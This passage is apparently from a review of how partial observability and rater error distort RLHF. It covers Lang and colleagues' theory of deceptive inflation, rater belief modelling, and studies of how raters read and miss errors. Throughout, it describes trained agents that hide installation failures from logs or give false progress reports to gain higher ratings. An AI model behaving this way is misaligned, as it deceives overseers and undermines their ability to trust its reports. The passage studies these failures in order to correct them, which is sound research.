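$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

*E*⁺ is the overestimation error and *E*⁻ is the underestimation error. A policy's errors, written with a bar, are the averages of these over everything the policy does. In the table, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2, an overestimate of 3. This happens half the time under the hiding policy, so its average overestimation error is 1.5. The open installation has none.

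A policy π shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy π*, if it raises the overestimation error and looks better as well:

$$\bar E^{+}(\pi) > \bar E^{+}(\pi^{*}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^{*})$$

It shows overjustification if it lowers the underestimation error and is really worse:

$$\bar E^{-}(\pi) < \bar E^{-}(\pi^{*}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi^{*})$$

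Policies here are compared with the truly best policy. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Attempting a hopeless installation in the open is overjustification, because it removes an underestimate of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues give a more familiar example, a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor is better informed as a result, but the student makes less progress.

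Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues justify the word "deceptive" by citing a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent can meet that standard without any representation of the rater, because training alone can select the command that discards errors. Some readers will think the word is too strong for this, but the definitions are still useful because a developer with access to the true outcomes could check whether an agent meets them without determining whether it intended to deceive.

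The central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the rater chooses according to the formula above, and that training finds a policy π with the highest possible apparent value. If π is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy π* that does not have the highest apparent value.

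The proof is short. For any sequence, one of the two errors is zero, and subtracting them gives the gap between apparent and true value. On average, then,

$$\bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than π* and is really worse, so its gap must be larger. Subtracting the equation for π* from the equation for π therefore gives

$$\left[\bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{+}(\pi^{*})\right] + \left[\bar E^{-}(\pi^{*}) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)\right] > 0$$

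If two numbers have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive. If the left bracket is positive, the rater overestimates π more than she does π*, which is deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, she underestimates π less than she does π*, which is overjustification.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It does not give the size of the loss or predict which failure will occur, and it does not apply where the best-looking policy is also the best. A policy can also be good even when the rater overestimates it. In one of the paper's further examples, the trained agent takes the best available action, although the rater overrates it. In another, the agent takes an inferior action that the rater underrates. An audit that looks only for misleading records would therefore flag some harmless policies and miss some inferior ones.

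The incentive applies to luck as well as to the agent's choices. In another example, an agent sometimes starts in a bad state that the rater cannot distinguish from a neutral one. It can get a higher rating by passing up a real reward and moving straight to a state that leaves its starting point unclear. When the starting state is good, the agent may accept a loss to reveal it.

### When success is silent

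In a reversed version of the example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows the NumPy installation only if it fails. A "verbose" option also shows success, but it fills the log with text that the rater would rather not read.

A working copy of NumPy adds 5 to the value of the task, a failure subtracts 1, and verbose output after a success costs *r*. Let *q* be the rater's trust, the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log does not mention NumPy. If *p* is the chance that the installation works, doing nothing looks better than a verbose installation whenever

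$$5q > p(5-r) - (1-p)$$

With *p* at 50% and *r* at 1, the threshold for *q* is 30%. If the rater's *q* is above the threshold, the agent installs Python, skips NumPy and receives credit for a success that did not happen. If it is below, the agent produces verbose logs that she does not want. The best policy is a quiet installation, but training never selects it, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure. In the simulations, the agent switched between the two behaviors at about the predicted threshold, except in four cases where it used verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would skip NumPy.

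At a *q* of 90%, the agent that skips NumPy also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because it is worse than the best policy and the rater no longer underestimates anything it does. Despite the name, the formal definition therefore includes agents that, like this one, have not justified their work to anyone.

### What ratings reveal when the belief is known

Part of the trouble is that the software wrongly assumes the rater sees everything, so Lang and colleagues ask what it could learn if it knew *B* exactly. In the NumPy example it could learn everything that matters. Suppose the rater gives the silent log 4.5 more than Python alone is worth, and the software knows that she puts a 90% probability on a quiet success. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the true value of NumPy. A distrustful rater with a *q* of 10% would give the same log only 0.5 more, and 0.5 divided by 0.1 is also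 5. The software can work out the value of Python alone from logs that have only one explanation.

In the CUDA example, even perfect knowledge of *B* is not enough to recover the true values. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent used the suffix, so ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Suppose both kinds are actually worth 10, and she thinks 10% of successes involved the suffix. Values of 19 with the suffix and 9 without it fit her ratings equally well, since 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 9 is also 10. An agent trained on those values would use the suffix.

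The general result, Theorem 5.2, describes everything that ratings leave open. If *G* is the true value function, then another function fits the same ratings exactly when it equals *G* plus a constant plus some *G′* that satisfies

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every record } o$$

*G′* must also be expressible as a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity. If this set contains only zero, ratings identify the true values up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy. Otherwise, more ratings cannot remove the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, *G′* adds 9 to one kind of success and subtracts 1 from the other.

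They tested the correction with a simulated rater in four settings. A reward model learned from the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible sequences, either in the standard way or with *B* built in. A planning algorithm then found the best policy for the learned rewards. In every setting, *r* was 1.

| Second package | Chance it installs | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | With *B* built in |
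|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips it | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly (best) |

Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. The theory guaranteed only the two NumPy results. Both CUDA settings had the ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. The simulation also gave the software the rater's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that without ambiguity, a small mistake about *B* causes only a small mistake about the values. With ambiguity, some of the value functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ignoring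 the problem and maximising *J*<sub>obs</sub>.

### Being wrong about a complete record

In the installation examples, the rater is uncertain because evidence is missing. The perception experiments were different, because the viewers who missed the gorilla had been shown it. For large tasks, it also becomes implausible that raters hold beliefs about whole sequences, since nobody who reviews a program considers every state the computer might have been in.

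Lang and Forré (2025) address both points in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, which generalises the earlier model. They describe outcomes by features, the properties that a rater cares about. Each outcome has a true strength λ<sub>i</sub> for each feature *i*, and the rater believes in a strength ε<sub>i</sub> after looking at the record. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is how much she values the feature, the true and apparent values are

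$$G = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i, \qquad G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i$$

and the error in her judgment is

$$G_{\text{obs}} - G = \sum_i w_i(\varepsilon_i - \lambda_i)$$

The model applies even when the record is complete. In filtering, ε<sub>i</sub> is lower than λ<sub>i</sub> for something that was in the record. For example, a reader who misses a wrong date believes that the answer contains no factual error. ε<sub>i</sub> is too high when a rater fills something in, such as a missing step, and credits the writer with a complete argument. In the formula, a large mistake about a feature with little weight barely changes the rating.

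Lang and Forré illustrate this with a rater who reviews code. She cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. She sees four pieces of code in full but does not notice that one contains a vulnerability. As far as she knows, none has one, so her ratings would be the same whatever she thought of vulnerabilities. Software that learns from her ratings could therefore assign any weight to vulnerabilities. If the weight were positive, the software could then train an agent to produce them.

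The remedy in their example is to add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she notices. Suppose that valid code is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability lowers its value by 10. She gives −8 to the code where she sees the vulnerability and 2 to the otherwise equal code where she misses it. Software that has a record of what she noticed can infer the reduction of 10 from the difference, and then correctly value the code she misjudged at −8. Software designed on the assumption that she noticed both vulnerabilities would treat the two scores as ratings of the same thing. It would average them to value such code at −3, and so estimate that a vulnerability lowers the value by 5, half the correct amount.

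Developers can recover correct values from the ratings if the rater's beliefs, across all the records she sees, vary enough to cover every feature that real outcomes can have. She can miss some flaws, as long as she sometimes catches each kind. A kind of flaw that no rater notices has no effect on the ratings, so nobody can learn from them that it is bad. Developers can test for this by planting a known kind of flaw in a range of outputs and checking whether any rater finds it.

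The software would still need a model of the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that this model can be broader than the true one, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity. Their example is a simplified version of the hovering robot hand, in which a hand presses a button on a grid of four squares and the rater watches from below. Some pairs of mirror-image positions look the same to her, so a reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty for pressing in the other would cancel out in her ratings. Assuming that she doesn't care whether the scene is upside down rules out such rewards and removes the ambiguity.

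For real systems, they suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features. One copy of the model would process the full outcome, and another, adapted to think like the rater, would process the record. The software would learn weights that predict the ratings from the second copy's activity, then apply them to the first copy's activity to value the outcome. To give the second copy the rater's blind spots, they propose a prompt, further training or an earlier, less capable version of the model. They describe this as the most speculative part of the plan and ran no experiments. A model asked to imitate a careless reader may still internally register an error that the reader would miss, and the method would then fail.

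If the only problem is missing evidence, they more simply suggest showing the reward model only what the rater saw while training it on her ratings. The model then cannot attribute her rating to something she could not see.

Their theory also requires values to be a weighted sum of features. This excludes many ordinary judgments, since a vulnerability may matter a lot in a public website but hardly at all in a script that one person runs once. A related proposal, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for what annotators know and how well they can judge.

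### Why more raters do not cure a shared error

Companies often deal with unreliable raters by asking several people and taking the majority view. Suppose that nine raters each have a 30% chance of preferring the worse of two outputs, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least five of them err, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{9-k} \approx 0.099$$

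or about 10%. Now suppose that the worse output creates an illusion that fools each rater 60% of the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.6 and 0.7 with 0.4 gives 73%, so the majority is wrong more often than a single rater. With 99 raters, the majority almost never errs at a 30% error rate, and at 60% it errs about 98% of the time.

A developer cannot tell from the overall error rate whether raters err independently or share an illusion. Suppose that half of all comparisons are so easy that nobody gets them wrong and the other half contain the illusion. The average rater then errs 30% of the time, as in the case of independent errors, but the majority of nine raters is wrong in about 37% of comparisons instead of 10%. To detect the difference, someone has to find out the right answers and check whether the errors fall on the same items. Measuring agreement between raters is not enough, because people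 who share an illusion also agree.

The Bradley–Terry formula used to fit reward models has the same weakness as a majority vote, as the earlier calculation for the hovering hand illustrates. The fitted difference in value only shrinks when raters make independent errors 30% of the time, but it reverses when an illusion fools 60% of them.

The perception experiments give reason to expect shared errors, since many viewers of the same film reported seeing a kick that it left out. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a conference talk on supervising AI models more capable than their evaluators, also warns that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Adding raters with different knowledge should help more than adding similar ones, if some of them can recognize the illusion and their answers carry enough weight.

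### How realistic the assumptions are

Lang and colleagues model a single rater with fixed values and no memory or mood that carries over between comparisons. A real rater who has just caught a hidden error will probably distrust the next log that shows no errors. Her suspicion in the CUDA example would then vary during the day, and the trained policy would depend roughly on its average. The threshold would be harder to predict, but the incentive to hide errors would remain as long as her typical suspicion stayed below it.

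Raters also don't calculate expected values. Lang and colleagues accept this and regard their assumption as generous, because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as serious. They also give an example in which no way of rating leads to the best policy. An agent has three possible actions. The best action and a mediocre one usually look identical to the rater, but the best one occasionally produces the result of the third action, which looks different. If the rater prefers the shared appearance, the mediocre action gets a higher average rating than the best one because it always produces that appearance. If she prefers the other appearance, the third action gets a higher average rating.

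The most important assumption may be that the rater's belief stays fixed while the agent's policy changes. Suppose an agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors. When that installation fails, the log shows only the drivers. A rater who knew the agent's policy would raise *h* to 100%. She would value that log at −5 when *r* is 1, which is worse than the −4 for an honest error, and training would stop favouring concealment. An appendix to the paper proves more generally that apparent and true average values are equal if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its consequences.

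Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but partial versions of it exist. Developers collect new ratings as a model changes, and they can tell raters about tricks that an earlier version used. If a trick leaves no trace in the records, raters cannot learn about it from the records alone, so someone has to check true outcomes for at least a sample of cases. Lang and colleagues mention a scheme that does this by mixing a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities also influence their preferences.

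The model also assumes that the record depends only on the state of the environment, and that the agent does not write it. This suits a log that the computer produces automatically, although the agent can still choose commands that leave less in it, but not a chat assistant that reports on its own work. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and tells the owner they are growing while they shrink. If the agent in the CUDA example could type "CUDA installed successfully" into the log and the rater believed it, every attempt would look like a success worth 11. An honest report, on the other hand, can reduce missing evidence. The model covers neither false nor honest reports, and both are common in current AI agents.

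For these reasons, the thresholds of 83% and 30% are illustrations, not estimates for any real system. The qualitative result requires far fewer assumptions. If two outcomes leave the same record, raters cannot favour one over the other, and training will tend to produce whichever is easier. Experiments on text have since tested whether training on the judgments of hurried raters makes a model more convincing without making it more correct.

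### Asking the AI about the hidden state

A rater who lacks evidence could also ask the system for it. An agent that has just seen an installation fail may represent that fact internally, even if the log omits it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". If the agent answered truthfully and the rater trusted its answers, her suspicion of a silent log would always be correctly set to either 0 or 100%. Apparent and true values would then match, and standard RLHF would find the best policy in both installation examples.

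Training a system to answer truthfully is difficult because rewarding the answers that raters judge correct brings back the original problem. A rater who cannot tell whether the installation failed also cannot tell whether a statement about it is true, so training could favour answers that match what she already believes. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

Some researchers try to avoid this by reading the model's internal activity directly. Lang and Forré cite several studies in which a simple linear formula applied to that activity could sometimes predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false, though they note that other researchers interpret such findings differently. *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training a separate AI model on many experiments on the model under study, so that it can answer questions about that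 model in ordinary language. These methods can help a rater only if the answers use her concepts, and an AI system may represent the state of a computer in terms that do not correspond to hers.

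## Recordings of where raters look before they choose

The mathematical models take the rater's belief as given and don't describe how she reads. Since 2025, several research groups have recorded people's mouse or eye movements while they compared AI outputs. The recordings show which parts of the outputs a rater looked at, for how long and in what order. With text, raters often choose without reading everything, and they tend to neglect the end.

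### Reading text through a moving window

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded reading over the internet with a web page that blurs all the text except the part near the mouse pointer. Readers must move the pointer along the lines, and the software logs how long it stays on each word. The researchers paid 300 native English speakers $3 each to complete a tutorial and then choose the more helpful chatbot response in each of ten pairs. The instructions asked them to read carefully and allowed them to re-read anything. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three annotators.

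A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, annotators read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. De Langis and colleagues did not expect coverage near 100%, because readers spend almost no time on words such as "a" and "the". Annotators skipped few words at the start of a response and more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected.

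The average numbers of skipped words are harder to interpret. De Langis and colleagues give 21.71 words for rejected responses and 15.63 for chosen ones, but rejected responses averaged 130 words and chosen ones 142, so 55% coverage would leave roughly 60 words unread in each. If the figures were percentages, coverage would be about 80%, which doesn't match 55% either. The paper does not define the figures, but they may count only the words after the point where an annotator stopped, which would be about 17% of a rejected response and 11% of a chosen one.

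Length does not obviously explain the gap. If annotators gave up after a certain number of words, they would leave more of the chosen responses unread, since those were longer on average. However, those averages may be based on the original dataset's labels, which the new annotators matched only 59% of the time. De Langis and colleagues also report no test that holds length constant. The direction of the gap is therefore better established than its size.

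In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a section they had already left. They re-read the response they chose in 38% of cases, the prompt in 26% and the rejected response in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check before submitting. They could notice a fault in that response this way, but they would still miss any strength in the part of the other response they had not read.

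### Mouse and webcam traces from people asking their own questions

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), workers judged answers to their own questions, whereas PreferRead's annotators judged answers to questions that other people had asked. The 59 workers, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chose Wikipedia topics they wanted to learn about and asked AI models at least three questions about each. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 of these tasks. Workers compared two responses side by side in 695 of them and saw one response at a time in the rest. The text was not blurred, and software used each worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. It logged the estimated gaze position and the mouse position about ten times a second.

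On average, people paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest, but where they looked also depended on the layout. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, and on the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few in the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand response faster. They soon reached the end of short responses and reread them, but with long ones they spent more of their time near the beginning. Individuals varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, while others turned back partway or hardly read the response.

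The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers after checking how much of the responses each had viewed and how well each could summarise the conversation. The remaining data therefore probably understate how often people skip text.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the traces could predict which of two responses a worker would prefer. Models given only the question and the responses chose correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A statistical model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the data they later tested the model on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

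The further someone had read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. People may keep reading a response because they already like it, or reading further may make them like it more. The data can't distinguish these explanations. In the first case, the unread part of the other response may be irrelevant to their choice. In the second, a response could lose merely because the rater stopped reading it too soon.

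The traces also proved useful in training. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1 mini score the new answers out of ten. Predictions that drew on mouse movements improved the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone and 0.11 for the workers' own clicks. The comparison with clicks is not quite fair, because the training method for the predictions also used each prediction's confidence, which the clicks lacked. Still, a rater's behaviour while reading seems to contain information about quality that a click loses. Training on this behaviour would also reward text that keeps people scrolling, whether or not it is correct.

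### Laboratory eye trackers

Dedicated eye trackers locate a reader's gaze more precisely than webcams, but people have to come to a laboratory to use them, so the samples are small. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people as they judged pairs of responses to 360 prompts. The responses averaged 58 words and appeared one after the other. The participants' eyes never landed on 51% of the words. The figure for PreferRead's annotators was 45%, so their overall coverage looks like ordinary reading and is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

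Participants spent longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. These labels come from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices. The responses' wording may account for some of the difference, since *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) explains that readers slow down and skip less when a text is hard. A program that predicts eye movements from the text alone also predicted slightly longer reading of the rejected responses. But on the 107 pairs where participants were unanimous, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that the program predicted no clear difference, while the human readers still showed one.

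In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 38 students as they read pairs of AI-written passages of about 65 words. Their dataset, GREAT, has 487 usable pairs. When passages had been rated highly by other people in an earlier study, the students looked at them for longer per pixel of text and moved their eyes backwards more often, but their eyes rested on the text for less time in total. The researchers had expected less time per pixel on these passages. Adding eye movements to a reward model raised its accuracy slightly, from 60.1% to 63.9%, on pairs for which students had a strong preference, but such pairs made up only about 30% of the data.

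When people compare images, the link between looking and choosing is clearest just before they decide. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people compare 60 pairs of AI-generated images each. People divided their gaze evenly between the two images until about a second before the decision, then shifted it towards the one they were about to choose. By the time they pressed the key, about 80% of looks went to that image. Over the whole trial, however, they looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other, for 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13. People who were unsure switched between the images more often.

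These results do not show whether raters saw the defects that should have decided their choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues left out pairs with severe flaws when they drew on existing datasets, and they did not analyse which parts of an image people looked at. They also cite evidence that looking at an option can itself help form a preference for it. If so, raters form part of their preference during the comparison, and a layout that draws the eye to one side could affect the rating.

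The link between viewing time and preference also varies across studies. Workers in IFLLM spent longer on responses they preferred, while participants in OASST-ETC spent longer per word on responses that earlier raters had rejected. People may look longer because they are interested, confused or suspicious, so a developer who wanted to use gaze to judge the quality of ratings would have to find out which reason applied in that task.

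### An easy decision or an imagined ending

Raters may stop early because they have already seen enough to decide. Someone who sees in the second sentence that a response has misunderstood the question has little reason to finish it, and reading the rest would make the data more expensive without changing the rating. De Langis and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call cognitive economy, and it fits their finding that people skip more of the response they reject.

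But a rater who stops early must also assume something about the rest of the response. She will usually expect it to continue much as it began, so her picture of the response combines the opening she read with an ending she imagined. This could mislead her even when she rejects a response, because a clumsy introduction may lead to the only correct solution. It is more worrying when she chooses a response, because she then endorses text she has not read. PreferRead's annotators skipped less of the responses they chose, but they still skipped some.

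Both descriptions can be true of the same rater. The effect on her ratings depends on how often the unread text would have changed her choice. If it would do so in 4% of pairs, stopping early could be reasonable, since it adds errors to 4% of the ratings and saves a lot of reading. But that rate might change during training. If raters reward good openings and rarely see endings, training puts strong pressure on a model to open well and much less to finish well.

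The reward model somewhat reduces this problem because it processes the whole response. If raters have penalised invented facts near the beginning of some responses, it may learn to penalise them at the end of others. It is less likely to learn to penalise faults that mostly occur at the end, such as a conclusion that contradicts the argument, because raters would seldom see them.

In a direct test, researchers would have raters read the part they skipped and choose again. They could also give two groups the same pair of responses with different endings and see whether the ratings differed. None of the studies that recorded reading ran either test, so they show where people stop reading but not how many ratings are wrong as a result.

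### Agreement between raters who skip the same passage

The best evidence against alarm about skipping is that De Langis and colleagues found almost identical coverage for pairs of annotators who made the same choice (58%) and pairs who made different ones (57%). If skipping caused many mistakes, one might expect people who read less to disagree more. The researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of annotation.

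Annotators who agreed re-read more often. Those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The slower reading and the switching probably reflect hard comparisons more than poor work, since people may hesitate most when the responses are close in quality.

However, agreement is a weak test of whether skipping does harm. Suppose that a response looks better than its rival until the last paragraph, which contains a serious error. Annotators who read that paragraph reject the response, and those who stop earlier choose it. If each annotator independently has a probability *q* of reading the paragraph, two of them make the same choice with probability

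$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Two annotators agree 82% of the time whether *q* is 90% or 10%, but at 90% they nearly always agree on the right answer, and at 10% on the wrong one. If better instructions raised *q* from 10% to 50%, far more annotators would choose correctly, yet agreement would fall to 50%. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the data had got worse.

Agreement in PreferRead was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If the two options are equally popular, this means two annotators would agree on about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the matching choices must therefore have been luck, which makes it harder to detect any effect of careless reading by comparing the two groups. Average coverage also doesn't show which words an annotator missed. If two people each read 57% of a response, only one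 of them may have seen the sentence that matters.

### From a trace to a belief

Even a perfect record of gaze would not show what the rater believed. People who missed the error in the question about Moses and the ark could have looked straight at his name. In one PreferRead example, a user asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties, and one response contains a remark that people use mayonnaise as a weapon. An annotator lingered on this remark and chose that response anyway. The trace doesn't show whether the annotator found the remark funny, struggled to understand it or decided it didn't matter.

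Readers can also take in more than the trace records. People can recognise a short or predictable word without looking straight at it, and on a partly blurred page they may be able to read the words next to the pointer. Comprehension questions would help distinguish skipped text from text read at a glance, but the GREAT experiment had none. IFLLM's workers wrote a brief summary of each conversation, which tests effort more than whether they noticed a particular error.

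Blurring the text also changes how people read it. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024), which introduced the method that PreferRead adapts, found that its reading times correlated well with those from eye trackers. *MouseView.js* describes a similar tool that approximated eye tracking when people explored a display deliberately, but not when something caught their eye by reflex. For example, a glaring typo further down a blurred page cannot attract attention, though it might on an ordinary screen.

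*Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian* (Oğuz, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the mouse method with eye tracking on sentences with grammatical errors. With the mouse, readers were about half as likely to go back in the text, and the errors slowed them down more than in eye tracking. The researchers suggest that slower reading may make people notice things they would otherwise miss. In PreferRead, the blur may therefore have made annotators more attentive to the words they uncovered and less willing to go back. The extra effort could also have led them to stop sooner, since several pilot participants complained that the mouse slowed them down.

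It is therefore unclear how much of the skipping in PreferRead would occur on an ordinary page. The laboratory studies used normal text, but their passages of about 60 words were too short to test this well. IFLLM is more helpful because its text was not blurred and many of its responses required scrolling. Its webcam data are imprecise, but they also show people giving more of their attention to the early part of a response, so the blur is unlikely to be the only reason PreferRead's annotators neglected the end.

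## Experiments on what raters of text miss and misjudge

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspected that raters overlook errors in confident writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, they varied the style of AI outputs and looked at how many errors other people found. They also carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves, to have a better judgment to compare with the raters'.

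### Confident wording and overlooked errors

Hosking and colleagues had five AI models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, or left the style open. One group of online workers marked the errors in each output, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs for each type of error.

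The table shows how often each side found an error. A factual error is a false statement about the world. A misstated request is an error in which the output changes something in the text the model was given, such as a figure from an article it was summarizing. The table excludes refusals to answer, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

| Style | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated request: workers | Misstated request: researchers |
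|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they marked was real, the workers caught fewer than one in ten of the assertive outputs that had a factual error, compared with more than half of the cautious ones. Complexity mattered much less. Workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

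The size of this skew is uncertain. The 300 outputs were spread over five styles, about 60 each, so the researchers' 24.6% and 12.5% probably represent around 14 and 6 outputs. The researchers also knew what they expected to find and could tell which texts were assertive. They noticed that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual errors.

The way the researchers combined judgments may also make individual workers look worse at noticing errors than they were. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, the researchers took the majority view of four judgments and counted a tie as half an error. If they did the same here, and each worker independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, the combined judgment would register only about 22% of the errors.

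The columns on factual errors don't cleanly separate missing evidence from reconstruction error. The screen usually didn't show the truth about a product or a recipe, but the instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The evidence was therefore available to workers who took the time, though they were paid 60 pence per pair of outputs. The columns on misstated requests are easier to interpret because workers could see both the request and the output, so failing to notice an error there was a reconstruction error. Workers missed most of these errors in the assertive outputs.

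Workers also reported errors that were probably not there. As an attention check, the earlier experiment sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different request. They correctly rated it irrelevant, but also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole response, which affects their answers to specific questions. A poor impression would then lead raters to see faults that are not there, much as a confident tone leads them to overlook faults.

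The same experiment tested how much each type of error lowered the overall score that other workers gave. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstated requests had much smaller effects. Workers who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Some of this neglect of errors therefore seems to depend on what the rating task asks people to think about.

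Across the styled outputs, assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone does not show that raters reward tone. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs scored equally well. They call this preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

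### The same move with and without the board

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly with newer models, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested confident wording and missing evidence separately. It used recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person who can see a target pattern but not the board tells an AI system which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The system replies with a message, such as a confirmation that it has placed the pink piece.

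The researchers recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom to read these exchanges from the person's side. After each message, participants could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. About 36% of the moves were correct. Participants were in five groups of 41 to 43 people, which saw the same moves with different records.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
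|---|---|---|
| Original message, board hidden | 79% | 78% |
| Original message, board shown | 65% | 30% |
| Accurate description of the piece added, board hidden | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus doubt wherever the AI had reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The first two rows are close to an ideal test for missing evidence because the outcome and the message stay the same and only the rest of the record changes. With the board hidden, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often, so their decisions contained no information about the outcome. With the board shown, they rejected most of the wrong moves. They rated the AI as sounding about equally confident in both conditions (86 and 83 out of 100), so the tone of the message did not stop them from using the evidence once they could see it. But they still accepted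 30% of the wrong moves, which suggests that they still made some reconstruction errors.

The last three rows concern wording. Adding doubt to wrong moves made people much less likely to accept them, but the researchers used the right answers to place the doubt, which no deployed system could do. In the last row, they placed it using the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes. People then rejected many correct moves too, and the gap between acceptance rates for correct and wrong moves shrank to 10 points, from 21.5 with the description alone. People responded to expressions of doubt whether or not the doubt was justified, the counterpart of Hosking and colleagues' finding on assertive text.

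Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the wording of an AI reply affects people's reliance on it when they can't see the answer. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied heavily on strongly worded openings in every language, and they were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. On a multiple-choice test, 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded most confidently were wrong. Deciding whether to trust a system is different from rating its output, but the result suggests that raters who speak different languages may interpret the same hedge differently.

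### Judging answers against the clock

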